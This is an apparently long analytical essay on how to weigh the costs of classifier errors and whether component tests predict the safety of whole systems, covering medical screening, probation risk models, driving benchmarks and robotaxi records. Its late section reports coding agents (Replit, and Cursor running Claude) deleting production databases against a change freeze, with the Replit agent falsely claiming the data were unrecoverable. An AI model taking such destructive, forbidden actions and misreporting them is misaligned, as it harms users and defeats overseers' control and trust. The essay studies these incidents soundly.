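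The median participant accepted up to a 45-point increase in the percentage of healthy people flagged. If 20 of every 10,000 people screened had cancer, the enhanced scan would find two more of them and, at that limit, cause about 4,500 more false positives, or 2,250 for each extra cancer. Patients accepted a median increase of 85 points and professionals 25, or roughly 4,250 and 1,250 false positives for each extra cancer.

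These large ratios depend on how rare the cancer is. If it were ten times as common, the same 45-point answer would imply only about 220 false positives per extra cancer. To use the answers elsewhere, an analyst must decide whether people were judging percentages or the number of people affected. A quarter of the participants never switched in the cancer scenario, so their answers give no finite ratio. Some of them may have been unwilling to trade a cancer for any number of false alarms, a sincere position that a developer cannot express as a number in a cost matrix.

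Boone's patients and professionals answered the same question about the same scan, but their answers differed by a factor of more than three. A hospital that consulted only its doctors would have chosen a much less sensitive setting than its patients wanted. Philadelphia's officials were judging different mistakes, so we can't conclude that patients consider a miss hundreds of times as bad as the officials did.

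### Choosing between results instead of naming a cost

Metric elicitation tries to infer a cost ratio without asking people to state one. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018) introduced the method, and *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (Hiranandani, 2021) extends it. People are often inaccurate when asked for absolute values, so the software shows them the results of two classifiers, asks which they prefer, and then searches for the costs that would explain their choices.

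Let *a* be the cost of a false positive and 1 − *a* the cost of a miss. The cost ratio is then (1 − *a*)/*a*, and by the threshold rule *a* is also the best probability threshold for acting. Finding someone's cost ratio therefore means finding the threshold whose results they like best.

The search starts with thresholds from 0 to 1. The software calculates one model's results at 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1, and the person compares neighbouring pairs. If their preferences follow a fixed cost ratio, the results get better up to the best threshold and worse after it. Someone who prefers 1/4 to both 0 and 1/2 must then have a best threshold between 0 and 1/2, so the software discards the upper half of the range and repeats the search on the lower half.

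Each round halves the range and takes up to four comparisons, though Hiranandani notes that three are enough in practice. If every answer is consistent, ten rounds (30 to 40 comparisons) reduce the range by a factor of about a thousand.

Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, tried this on ten people aged 25 to 28, all graduates or graduate students. They compared charts showing how many of 100 patients a system had correctly or wrongly labelled as having cancer. The search stopped after five rounds, when the range was 1/32 wide. The results were:

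| Cost of a miss, in false positives | Participants |
|---|---|
| About 2 | 2 |
| 6 to 7 | 6 |
| 31 | 2 |

The participants then made 15 more choices between random pairs. The elicited costs predicted between 73 and 100 percent of each person's choices, and more than 85 percent for nine of the ten participants. In interviews afterwards, everyone said that missing a cancer was worse than a false alarm, but nobody could say with full confidence how much worse. They agreed that comparing results was easier.

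Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they had no baseline for judging these percentages, and a calculation suggests that the test was too easy. In about half of all random pairs, one system is better on both kinds of error, so any weighting of the errors predicts the same choice. For pairs drawn as Hiranandani describes, weighting both errors equally would correctly predict about 80 percent of the choices of someone whose true ratio was 7 to 1. Ratios of 7 to 1 and 31 to 1 would give different predictions for only about one pair in 29. Fifteen pairs therefore can't show whether the method found the right ratio, although they suggest most participants chose fairly consistently.

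The final range is also less precise than it looks. For the two participants at 31 to 1, it runs from about 1/64 to 3/64, so their ratios could be anywhere from 20 to 63. Even ten rounds would not distinguish 1,000 to 1 from 10,000 to 1, because both thresholds fall in the bottom thousandth of the scale. The method is therefore least precise for the severe harms that matter most to safety. Searching over ratios instead of thresholds could correct this, but people would then have to compare extremely rare errors, which charts of 100 patients cannot show.

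The participants also wanted to know more about the consequences. Some asked about the stage of the cancer, the side effects of treatment, or the financial and emotional burden of a false alarm. Those facts determine how bad the mistakes are, and without them the participants had to guess. The method helps people express a preference, but it does not include information about what happens after a prediction.

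*Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues, 2025) extends the search to other features of a classifier, such as its price or speed. "Cost" here means the cost of running the classifier, not the harm of an error. In simulations with two classes and two extra features, the method recovered the correct weights to two decimal places after 120 comparisons. With three classes and three features, it needed 200. A program with fixed preferences gave the answers, so the results show that the search works for someone who has stable preferences and never tires. The ten-person study is too small to show whether people's preferences are that stable.

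### When a range of costs is enough

Often nobody needs an exact ratio, because the same choice is best across a wide range. Take models A and B from the earlier comparison, in which 100 of 1,000 patients had a disease. If a miss costs *r* times as much as a false alarm, A's 200 false alarms and 20 misses cost 200 + 20*r*, and B's 500 false alarms and 5 misses cost 500 + 5*r*. Following up nobody costs 100*r*, and following up everyone costs 900. The cheapest option depends on *r*:

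| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5 | Follow up nobody |
| 2.5 to 20 | Model A |
| 20 to 80 | Model B |
| Above 80 | Follow up everyone |

If everyone involved puts the ratio between 5 and 15, they can choose model A without settling on a number. If their answers range from 10 to 50, they can't decide between A and B, but they can rule out the other two options. Going by their ratios, two of the ten participants would follow up nobody in this example, six would choose A and two would choose B. Anyone as tolerant of false positives as Boone's patients would follow up everyone.

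Cost curves plot the same comparison on a graph. Chris Drummond and Robert Holte, who developed them, put the relative cost of the two errors and the frequency of the classes on the horizontal axis and the expected cost on the vertical one. A classifier with a fixed threshold appears as a straight line, and the best classifier at any point is the one with the lowest line. A user can see how wrong their estimate would have to be before another classifier became the better choice.

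In Philadelphia, the murder model is better than flagging nobody or everyone only if a miss is between about 15 and 155 times as bad as a false alarm. The officials had accepted ratios from 7 to 12, so if those numbers really measured the relative harm of the two mistakes, the model was not worth using at any of them. For the later model of serious offences, the range is 1.6 to 22. This includes both the leaders' first answer of 10 and the final 2.6, so the department was right to use the model on either figure. But the range does not settle where to set the threshold, which determined how many people came under close supervision.

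The boundaries are estimates. Lovell, Capra and colleagues (2022), in *Never Mind the Metrics*, warn that uncertainty from limited test data can easily exceed the measured difference between two classifiers, particularly when one class is rare. The murder model's lower boundary depends on only 147 correctly flagged people. Chance variation in that number alone would put the boundary anywhere from about 13 to 18.

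Many researchers avoid choosing costs by reporting a score that covers all thresholds. The most common is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of true cases found against the share of healthy people wrongly flagged. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy person, and calculating it appears to require no costs.

In 2009 the statistician David Hand showed that the area can be read as an average over cost ratios, with weights that depend on the classifier. If a model gives calibrated probabilities and users set the best threshold for their costs, the weight on each threshold is proportional to how many people receive that probability. The area therefore mainly reflects how well a model serves users with a cost ratio of 99 to 1 if it gives most patients a probability of about 1 percent, and 4 to 1 if it gives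 most patients about 20 percent. Hand compared this to measuring people's heights with rulers of different lengths, because the relative cost of a missed cancer can't depend on which model a hospital uses.

Hand's alternative, the H-measure, averages over the same distribution of costs for every classifier. Peter Flach and colleagues replied in 2011 that the area under the curve is also consistent if we don't assume that users choose the best threshold. That is a fair defence of the score as a measure of ranking, but it doesn't help a hospital that knows roughly what its mistakes cost, because an average over all cost ratios includes many that nobody there would accept. The hospital would learn more from a cost curve over the range it considers plausible.

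### When the people affected disagree

If the range is too wide to settle the choice, a common response is to average people's answers, but the result depends on whether we average their cost ratios or their thresholds. The mean of the ten participants' cost ratios is about 10.6, because the two people at 31 pull it up. Averaging their thresholds and converting the result back to a ratio gives about 5.5. Nothing in the answers shows which calculation is right. The median, about 6.5, avoids much of this problem, but it would stay the same if the two most worried participants had said 3,000 instead of 31.

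An average also reflects only the views of the people the researchers asked. Berk and colleagues asked the department's officials, who would not themselves suffer the needless supervision or the murders. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* treats relative costs as a policy choice for stakeholders and argues that they should be the same for every group of offenders. This would prevent a model from treating a false alarm as less serious for one racial group than for another. But the same ratio can still leave some people harmed more than others, for example if frequent appointments with a probation officer cause some to lose their jobs while others lose only an afternoon.

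Negotiation lets people explain their reasons and change their minds after seeing the results, as Philadelphia's leaders did. Building a model, looking at its errors and adjusting the ratio probably led to a better decision than holding them to their first answer. But the final number can look like a considered judgement about harm when staffing largely determined it. Anyone who later reads that a missed serious offender is "2.6 times as costly" as a false alarm could easily misunderstand what the department had decided.

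An authority can instead set a limit, as aviation regulators do for failures per flight hour. Everyone then works to the same standard, and a particular body is responsible for it. Engineers who start from the whole system usually rely on such limits, so they don't need a cost ratio for each component. But a limit on one kind of error still implies a trade-off with the other. Suppose a regulator allowed at most 10 missed cases per 100, which rules out model A and leaves model B. B finds 15 more cases than A and raises 300 more false alarms. The regulator would have decided that finding a case is worth at least 20 false alarms, even if the rule didn't cover false alarms and nobody had consulted the 300 people affected.

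## Whether tests of a component predict how the whole system behaves

Testers usually count a component's errors on recorded data. In these open-loop tests, the component's output does not affect its later inputs. If a driving model steers slightly too far left in one frame, the next frame still shows the view from the middle of the lane. In a closed-loop test, the steering moves the car, so the next frame shows the view from further left. The model may have seen few such views in training, so it is more likely to make another error and drift further. The error rate in use can therefore be much higher than the error rate on the recording.

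### How a small error rate can lead to a large cost

Imitation learning trains a component to choose the action that an expert, such as a human driver, would choose. Suppose the component chooses wrongly at a rate e in the situations the expert meets, and a task has T steps, each with a penalty of at most 1. If an error affected only its own step, the expected total penalty would be at most eT. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can compound until the total is on the order of eT². With e = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, eT is 0.1 and eT² is 100.

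A simple case reaches this limit. Suppose a model takes a wrong turn at the first step in one run out of ten, never returns to the expert's route, and incurs the full cost of 1 at each of the 1,000 steps. It makes no other errors on the expert's route, so a test on recorded runs finds one error in every 10,000 steps. The expected cost per run is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. If the wrong turn is instead equally likely at every step, the expected cost is still about 48, because failed runs go wrong about halfway through on average.

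The cost is much lower if the system can recover. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the expected extra cost is at most uTe, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If an expert could always get back on course within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is. With u = 5, the limit in the example is 0.5. Like severity, u depends on the context. A slight steering error is easy to correct on a wide, empty road but may be impossible to correct in time beside a cyclist.

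In this second formula, however, e is the error rate in the situations that the component itself brings about. Testers cannot measure it on recordings of the expert, so they have to let the component act. DAgger, the training method that Ross and colleagues propose, also lets the component act. The expert then states what they would have done in each situation the component reached, and the developers add these answers to the training data. The method worked well in Super Mario Bros. and a kart-racing game, but on a public road the component's errors would endanger people while the developers collected the data.

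### When errors compound

The eT² result is a worst case, and theorists have since worked out more precisely when it occurs. In 2024 Foster, Block and Misra proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the gap between the learned model and the expert need only grow in proportion to T if the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, the candidate models include one that matches the expert, the system uses the same model at every step, and training uses the log loss. This loss is higher the less probability a model gave to the expert's action. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap did not widen on longer tasks once they had scaled the total reward to be the same for every length.

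Their proof compares whole runs instead of adding up an error for each step, which suggests that testers would do better to measure q, the share of complete runs in which the component ever departs from the expert. The expected extra cost is at most qT. In the example of the wrong turn, q is 0.1 and qT is 100, which is the actual expected extra cost. A tester who knows only that e is 0.0001 cannot tell whether the cost is 100 or close to zero.

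Human drivers do not meet the first condition, because the same driver may brake a little earlier or later on different days. For experts whose choices vary, Foster and colleagues show that growth proportional to T² is sometimes unavoidable, although a condition similar to recovery can reduce it to T. The second condition is also doubtful in practice. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that when no candidate model can match the expert, a learner could in principle still avoid amplifying its errors, but there is a limit to how far any computationally efficient method can reduce the amplification.

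Compounding can be far worse when actions are continuous, such as steering angles or robot arm movements. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that the error in use can exceed the error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with T. This can happen even if disturbances to the system die out on their own and both the expert and the imitator act smoothly. In the proof, the demonstrations fit two different systems, so they do not show which one the learner is controlling, and the behaviour that steadies one destabilises the other. In a simulation of such a system, sending no control signals eventually worked better than any of the learned controllers.

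Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways around their result. One is to collect demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations. Another is action chunking, in which a robot carries out several planned actions before it uses a new observation. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both. Chunking makes the robot act on old information, and Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, found that this was part of the benefit. On 90 simulated tasks, controllers that chose each action from an observation several steps old did at least as well as those that used chunks. An older observation contains less of the controller's own recent error, so the controller is less likely to compound that error. The same trained network's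 errors can therefore compound more or less depending on how the surrounding software carries out its predictions.

### Driving models with equal errors and different results

These theorems describe what can happen, and researchers have tested driving models both on recorded data and in simulators to find out what does happen. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 models to steer from camera images in CARLA, a driving simulator. They measured each model's steering error on recorded driving and then let it attempt 25 journeys. In a town that was not in the training data, two models had the same mean squared error, 0.0066, but one completed 4 percent of its journeys and the other 56 percent.

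Codevilla and colleagues looked more closely at another pair of models with similar average errors. One model drove well, while the other crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. The crashing model's predictions looked no worse over most of the recording, but it made a large error during a turn. Such a brief error hardly affects an average over hours of mostly straight driving.

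Among the better half of the models, the correlation between steering error and the share of journeys completed had a strength of only 0.39, where 1 is a perfect relationship. It rose to 0.77 when the recordings included views from cameras pointing 30 degrees to the left and right. This fits the theory of compounding errors, because the side views resemble what a car sees when it is pointing the wrong way, and so test whether the model can recover. Testers can evidently make recorded data more informative by including situations that a good driver would rarely get into.

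The 2018 tests used simple towns, and the models controlled only the steering. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, compared 82 models on 36 longer routes, where the models also controlled speed. Two error measures whose correlations with driving success were about 0.65 in the 2018 tests had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with a broader driving score. Aich and colleagues proposed giving more weight to errors in situations where the model is uncertain. To estimate uncertainty, they ran each network several times on the same input with random parts switched off and measured how much its outputs varied. The weighted measure had a correlation of 0.69 with the driving score, 0.08 higher than any earlier measure.

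That is a useful improvement, but a correlation of 0.69 still leaves about half of the variation in driving scores unexplained. The 82 models were variants of one design, many of them the same network at different stages of training, so they amount to fewer than 82 independent tests. The new measure combines several errors using weights that the researchers optimised, which could make the result too favourable. On small remote-controlled vehicles, it usually predicted driving better than the older measures, but on longer outdoor routes a simple average of the action errors predicted the driving score better.

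All of these studies tested models that steer the car directly. There is less evidence on object detectors, whose errors affect the car only through a planner. Aich and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Schreier and colleagues, who found that the nuScenes detection score is a better guide to closed-loop driving than earlier detection metrics. The nuScenes score does not use a planner, so even an ordinary component test can contain some information about driving.

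### A correlation of 0.90 from eight models

The highest correlation comes from a score designed with safety in mind. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected other researchers' published results for driving models tested both open-loop and closed-loop. The open-loop results came partly from NAVSIM, a benchmark that checks a planned four-second path against recorded traffic. Its composite score covers collisions, staying on the road, time to a possible collision, comfort and progress along the route. The closed-loop results came from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA.

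| Open-loop measure | Models | Rank correlation with closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human driver's path | 7 | −0.36 |
| NAVSIM composite score | 8 | 0.90 |
| NAVSIM progress measure alone | 8 | 0.83 |
| NAVSIM collision measure alone | 8 | 0.45 |

The correlation in the first row is negative, as expected, since a smaller distance should go with better driving, but it is not statistically significant. With seven models, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.79 to be significant. The individual results that Wang and colleagues list give an even weaker correlation, about −0.14. These results show that nobody should rely on the distance from a human driver's path, but seven models are too few to show that it is useless.

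The correlations are also uncertain because they come from only eight models. A rough 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.90, and from about −0.4 to 0.9 for the collision measure's correlation of 0.45. The second correlation would rise to about 0.67 without SafeDrive, which had the best collision result but only the fifth-best driving score. The collision results all lie between 97.8 and 99.5, so small differences change the ranking. Driving scores can vary by about 5 points when the same model repeats the test, which is more than the 2.3 points between the third- and fourth-placed models.

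Wang and colleagues suggest that SafeDrive drives too cautiously and loses points for being slow, which may be part of the explanation. But Bench2Drive results come in two versions, and the eight scores are from the one that reports slow driving separately. The seven results in the first row of the table are from the other version, so the correlations of −0.36 and 0.90 are not based on exactly the same score.

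The closed-loop score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. It does not measure harm, because a car that hits a pedestrian and completes the route scores 50, the same as a car that harms nobody but stops halfway. The factor for hitting a pedestrian is also the same at 5 mph as at 40 mph. In the version that penalises slow driving, each instance has a factor of 0.7, so two instances (0.49) lower the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does.

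Unsurprisingly, then, progress predicts the score better than collisions do. The correlation of 0.90 can help a developer predict which model will complete the most routes, but it is much less useful for predicting which will injure the fewest people, because a model can score high by making good progress despite an occasional collision.

Open-loop tests may be a better guide when developers compare versions of the same design. Wang and colleagues cite research at Waymo, the robotaxi company, which found that open-loop loss and closed-loop failures decreased together in a regular way as developers added data and computing power. The relationship did not hold across different designs. A company could reasonably use recorded data to check whether a new version of a model is better than the previous one, and still need closed-loop tests before switching to a different design.

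Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, recommend using at least one planning test on real recordings and one closed-loop test with traffic that reacts. Each makes up for some of the other's weaknesses, because the recordings come from real roads, while in the simulator the car's actions affect what happens next. They also warn that a correlation between two benchmarks cannot establish true safety. A simulator may leave out the conditions in which people get hurt, so a component test could predict the simulator's results perfectly without predicting those injuries.

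### How many miles would show that a car is safe

If component tests are an uncertain guide, a manufacturer could instead count how often the complete car hurts people. This measures harm directly and includes the effects of every component, planner rule and passer-by, but it takes a very long time because serious harm is rare per mile. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how long in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation.

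Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a self-driving fleet had the same rate r, the chance of no deaths in m miles would be exp(−rm). To have 95 percent confidence that the fleet's rate is no higher, this chance must be at most 5 percent, so

m = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. If one death occurred along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Less severe outcomes are more frequent and need far fewer miles:

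| What the test must establish, with 95 percent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The rate itself, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |

These figures assume that the rate stays constant and that events are independent. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove cars safe through test driving alone before putting them on sale, and would need other methods.

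### Waymo's record and the closed lanes

Ten years later, Waymo's mileage is close to the first of those figures. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The analysis found that Waymo's cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

This is strong evidence about injuries. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about 208 over the same 270 million miles. A reduction of 82 percent would leave about 37, and chance could not plausibly explain that gap. Waymo used a different baseline, intended to match the conditions in which its cars drive. That choice is open to question, but the baseline would have to be more than five times too high to remove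 the advantage. The data show little about deaths, because human drivers would average only about three over that distance.

Waymo issued recalls in June and November 2026 after its cars entered closed freeway lanes. In the later incidents, several cars drove into a construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept operating on city streets. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that one of the company's latest recalls had no fix yet.

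The two facts are consistent. An injury count includes only events in which someone was hurt, but a car in a closed lane is a hazard even when no worker is standing there. Even if such cars did cause injuries, the average might hardly change. Suppose one mile in 100,000 passes through a closure, and the cars crash there 100 times as often as human drivers do on an average mile. This would reduce Waymo's advantage only from 82 percent to 81.9 percent, although road workers in the closed lanes would bear much of the extra risk.

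The record also covers many versions of the software, on a changing set of roads. It is weak evidence about different conditions, such as a closed freeway lane at night, just as the military tanker's record was when Boeing cited it for the 737 MAX. Regulators can ask for the record on each type of road separately, but each part then covers fewer miles.

Software updates also divide the evidence among versions. Suppose a company drives 4 million miles a week and installs new software every month, so each version covers about 17 million miles. If its injury rate is 82 percent below the national rate, the company would expect about 2.4 injuries per version, and about 4.8 from a version twice as dangerous. But even an unchanged version would cause five or more injuries in about one month in ten, so the company could easily overlook a more dangerous version or raise a false alarm about a safe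 one.

Miles driven before a software update still count as evidence afterward, because most of the software and most of the streets stay the same. How much they count depends on what changed. A new colour on the passenger's screen should not affect safety, but a new rule for when to pull over could matter enormously in a situation that almost never occurs, as Cruise's dragging accident showed. To tell which kind of change they are dealing with, engineers need to know how the components affect one another, and they can't learn that from a total of miles and injuries.

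Component tests can help with rare contexts. Before a fleet uses freeways, testers could show its perception software thousands of recorded or staged lane closures without putting anyone at risk. Encountering that many by chance would take years. These tests would reveal whether the software fails to recognise a closure, but only a test of the whole system would reveal whether the planner, after receiving a correct report of the cones, still steers around them into the closed lane.

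### Adding errors to a system while it drives

Researchers could learn more about the link between the two kinds of test by introducing component errors in closed-loop simulation and measuring the resulting harm. Goyal (2026) did something similar for robot arms in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*. At many points in twelve simulated tasks, Goyal added a small error to one action and compared the run with an otherwise identical run. Where the controller made random choices, both runs used the same random numbers, so any difference between them came from the added error.

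Let d be the distance between the two runs after j steps. Goyal fitted the line

log d = α + λj

The error grows when λ is positive and shrinks when it is negative. In demonstrations of a task with a can, the median λ was 0.009, or growth of about 24 percent over the 24 steps measured. In a more precise task with a square part, it was 0.017, or about 50 percent. At most points the results were too small or too uncertain to classify. At the rest, errors grew more often than they shrank. Letting the controller choose a new action at every step rarely turned growth into clear shrinkage.

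Goyal measured distances between movements, not harm, and the added errors were small. Testers could adapt the method to driving by removing a pedestrian from the detector's output for half a second, letting the tracker, planner and brakes respond as usual, and repeating the run without the error. They would record whether the car hit anyone, how fast it was going and, if there was no collision, how close it came. They would sort the results by speed, lighting, distance and other conditions. The added missed detections should match real ones in how long they last and how they occur together. Testers could start with *EMPERROR*, the model that Hanselmann and colleagues trained to imitate real detectors' mistakes.

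The results would give s(c), the average harm that a miss adds in context c. Ordinary component tests already provide m(c), the detector's miss rate in that context, and driving records provide P(c), the share of pedestrians whom the car encounters there. Together they predict the expected harm per pedestrian from missed detections:

Σ P(c) × m(c) × s(c), summed over all contexts

Suppose 95 percent of pedestrians are on slow streets in daylight, where the detector misses 1 percent of them and each miss adds 0.2 units of harm. The other 5 percent are on fast roads at night, where it misses 4 percent and each miss adds 30 units. The slow streets then contribute an average of 0.0019 units of harm per pedestrian and the fast roads 0.06, for a total of about 0.062.

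The decisive check of this prediction would be to run the system with its real detector and no added errors, and measure how much more harm occurs than in runs with perfect detection. The predicted difference is 0.062 units. If the measured and predicted figures agreed for several detectors and planners, including some not used to measure s(c), manufacturers would have good reason to trust component tests weighted in this way. Disagreement would mean that the list of contexts is missing something important, or that errors combine in ways that testing them one at a time does not capture.

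None of the driving studies described here has made this comparison. It would require a simulator in which pedestrians and other drivers react realistically, and it could not cover a context that nobody thought to simulate. But it would show which measurements a manufacturer has to repeat after an update. A new braking rule changes s(c), so testers would have to repeat the error-injection runs but could keep the detector's measured miss rates. A new detector changes m(c), and testers could reuse the old values of s(c) only if the new detector's misses were similar to the old one's in duration and pattern.

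## Whether a general-purpose model can be called safe apart from its use

A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot or coding tool, is a learned component whose developer does not know which systems it will be part of. A hospital may use it to summarise patients' notes, a bank to answer customers and a programmer to write code. By contrast, the maker of a pedestrian detector can assume that a planner will receive the output and that a miss could injure someone. Many of a language model's inputs also have no single correct answer.

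The developer of a general-purpose model knows neither the function H in the expected harm E[H(f(x), y, c)] nor how often each context c will occur. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that this makes the model's risk intractable to evaluate, because it has so many applications, each with its own risks. Khlaaf proposes borrowing a practice from makers of self-driving cars, who specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which a car is meant to work. Once someone has specified a domain for a language model, analysts can list hazards and rate their severity. But the model is then part of a known system, so this does not settle what a developer can say about its safety before a domain is specified.

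### Phishing emails and ordinary emails

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can settle a question about safety by looking at the model alone. Their main example is phishing. A scammer's email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment, as an ordinary office email might. Only the attachment or the linked web page is malicious, and the model that writes the email never receives either. It could avoid helping scammers only by refusing to write such emails for anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences where the attack arrives, in email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

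The threshold rule shows how strong this argument is. Suppose one in 10,000 requests for a persuasive work email comes from a scammer, and nothing in the request reveals this. Refusing all such requests makes sense only if helping one scammer is about 10,000 times as bad as turning away one honest user. That seems unlikely, since scammers can write their own emails and scanners block many of those emails.

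For other requests, the same lack of information can justify a refusal. Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed intimate images made without consent as an exception to their rule. They later withdrew the exception in a footnote, because a model has no information about whether the person in the image has consented. But they still think developers should block all such images, because this would inconvenience honest users much less than blocking all emails would.

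They also apply the claim mainly to misuse, including students cheating on homework. They think it applies less strongly to accidents and bias, and that it makes sense to test models for flawed legal or medical advice. Even for misuse they allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it. Choosing between them takes skill, and O'Keefe considers blanket statements against either unhelpful. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor's exceptions are safeguards in the model. A safeguard in the model has the practical advantage of going wherever the model goes, while an email scanner protects only the people who have one. But someone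 who can download and retrain a model may be able to remove its safeguards.

### Upstream and downstream safety

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes AI safety as divided between two professions. In upstream safety, AI developers test a general model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and add controls before they know how people will use it. Downstream safety is traditional safety engineering, which assesses a system in its context of use. In the paper's example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on the force it applies to frail people. In a factory, the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before maintenance staff approach.

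Engineers have tried to assess parts without knowing how they will be used, and the car standard ISO 26262 has a procedure for this. McDermid and colleagues report that it is difficult in practice. One of them advised on an electric motor that car makers could fit to each front wheel and the rear axle, or use only at the rear, either singly or in pairs. Analysing every possible arrangement was more complex than analysing one actual design, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

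The developer's work on a model still matters to the engineers who build on it. If a thousand products use the same model, one flaw can affect all of them, and the model's developer is best placed to find it. Safety engineers use the term "common mode failure" for systems failing in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they share a software design. McDermid and colleagues suggest that developers could use the concept to assess their own guardrails, since several layers of protection are little better than one if the same trick gets past all of them.

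### The same command in a chat and in a live database

The phishing argument depends on a person who hides their purpose, but context also matters when everyone is honest and the model makes a mistake. Suppose a chatbot wrongly suggests a command that deletes a database. The user can read the suggestion and ignore it. An agent is a model connected to tools that carry out its commands. If an agent with access to the database produces the same command, the data are deleted, even though the error rate is the same in both cases.

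In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reports, largely from Lemkin's posts, that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, even though Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. The agent also wrongly reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered them manually.

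According to Lemkin's company, SaaStr, Replit's platform could not enforce a freeze, so the order could work only if the model followed it. SaaStr also says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which may explain the false report.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company had begun to separate development databases from those used by live products, improved its system for restoring data and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat. Analytics India Magazine also lists a one-click restore from backups and compulsory access to internal documentation for agents. Replit's user guide now states that each published app gets its own production database.

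None of these measures requires retraining the model. With separate databases, the same mistaken command deletes only development data. In the planning mode, it appears only as text on a screen, and a working restore function makes the loss temporary. These three measures reduce the harm of an error even if errors are just as common. Access to documentation instead gives the model information that could prevent a mistake.

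### Whether a model can read the stakes from its context

That last measure points to a serious objection. A pedestrian detector receives only pixels, but a language model can receive instructions, file names and documentation, including the fact that a database is live and has no backup. Part of the context c then becomes part of the input x. A capable model could check carefully before an irreversible command and work quickly on a test copy. Its remaining errors would then occur mostly where they do little harm, making the covariance between errors and the harm they cause negative. A developer who trained this caution into a model would make it safer even in systems that nobody has designed yet.

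The Replit agent had been told about the freeze and deleted the data anyway. Models have improved since, but there is a similar account of a newer one. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a user called lifeof_jer describes how the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted a company's production database and its backups in nine seconds. When asked to explain, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. This is one customer's account, and the agent's later explanation is poor evidence of what led to the command. Incident reports are also poor evidence of how often models are careful, because people rarely report cases where nothing went wrong.

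A direct test would give a model the same task with high and low stakes and compare its errors. Two studies from 2026 provide indirect evidence. Both gave models information about the stakes and varied how the agents were organised.

### A sepsis classifier built by one agent or by nine

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They told the agents that a missed case is fatal, treatment costs $4,000 and discharging a patient costs $500. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of $1,000 or less.

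These goals conflict. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but a budget averaging $1,000 pays to treat only 14 people, so software that kept to the budget would miss at least half of the cases. The agents were given both goals and had to decide how many false alarms and how much spending to accept to avoid missing a case.

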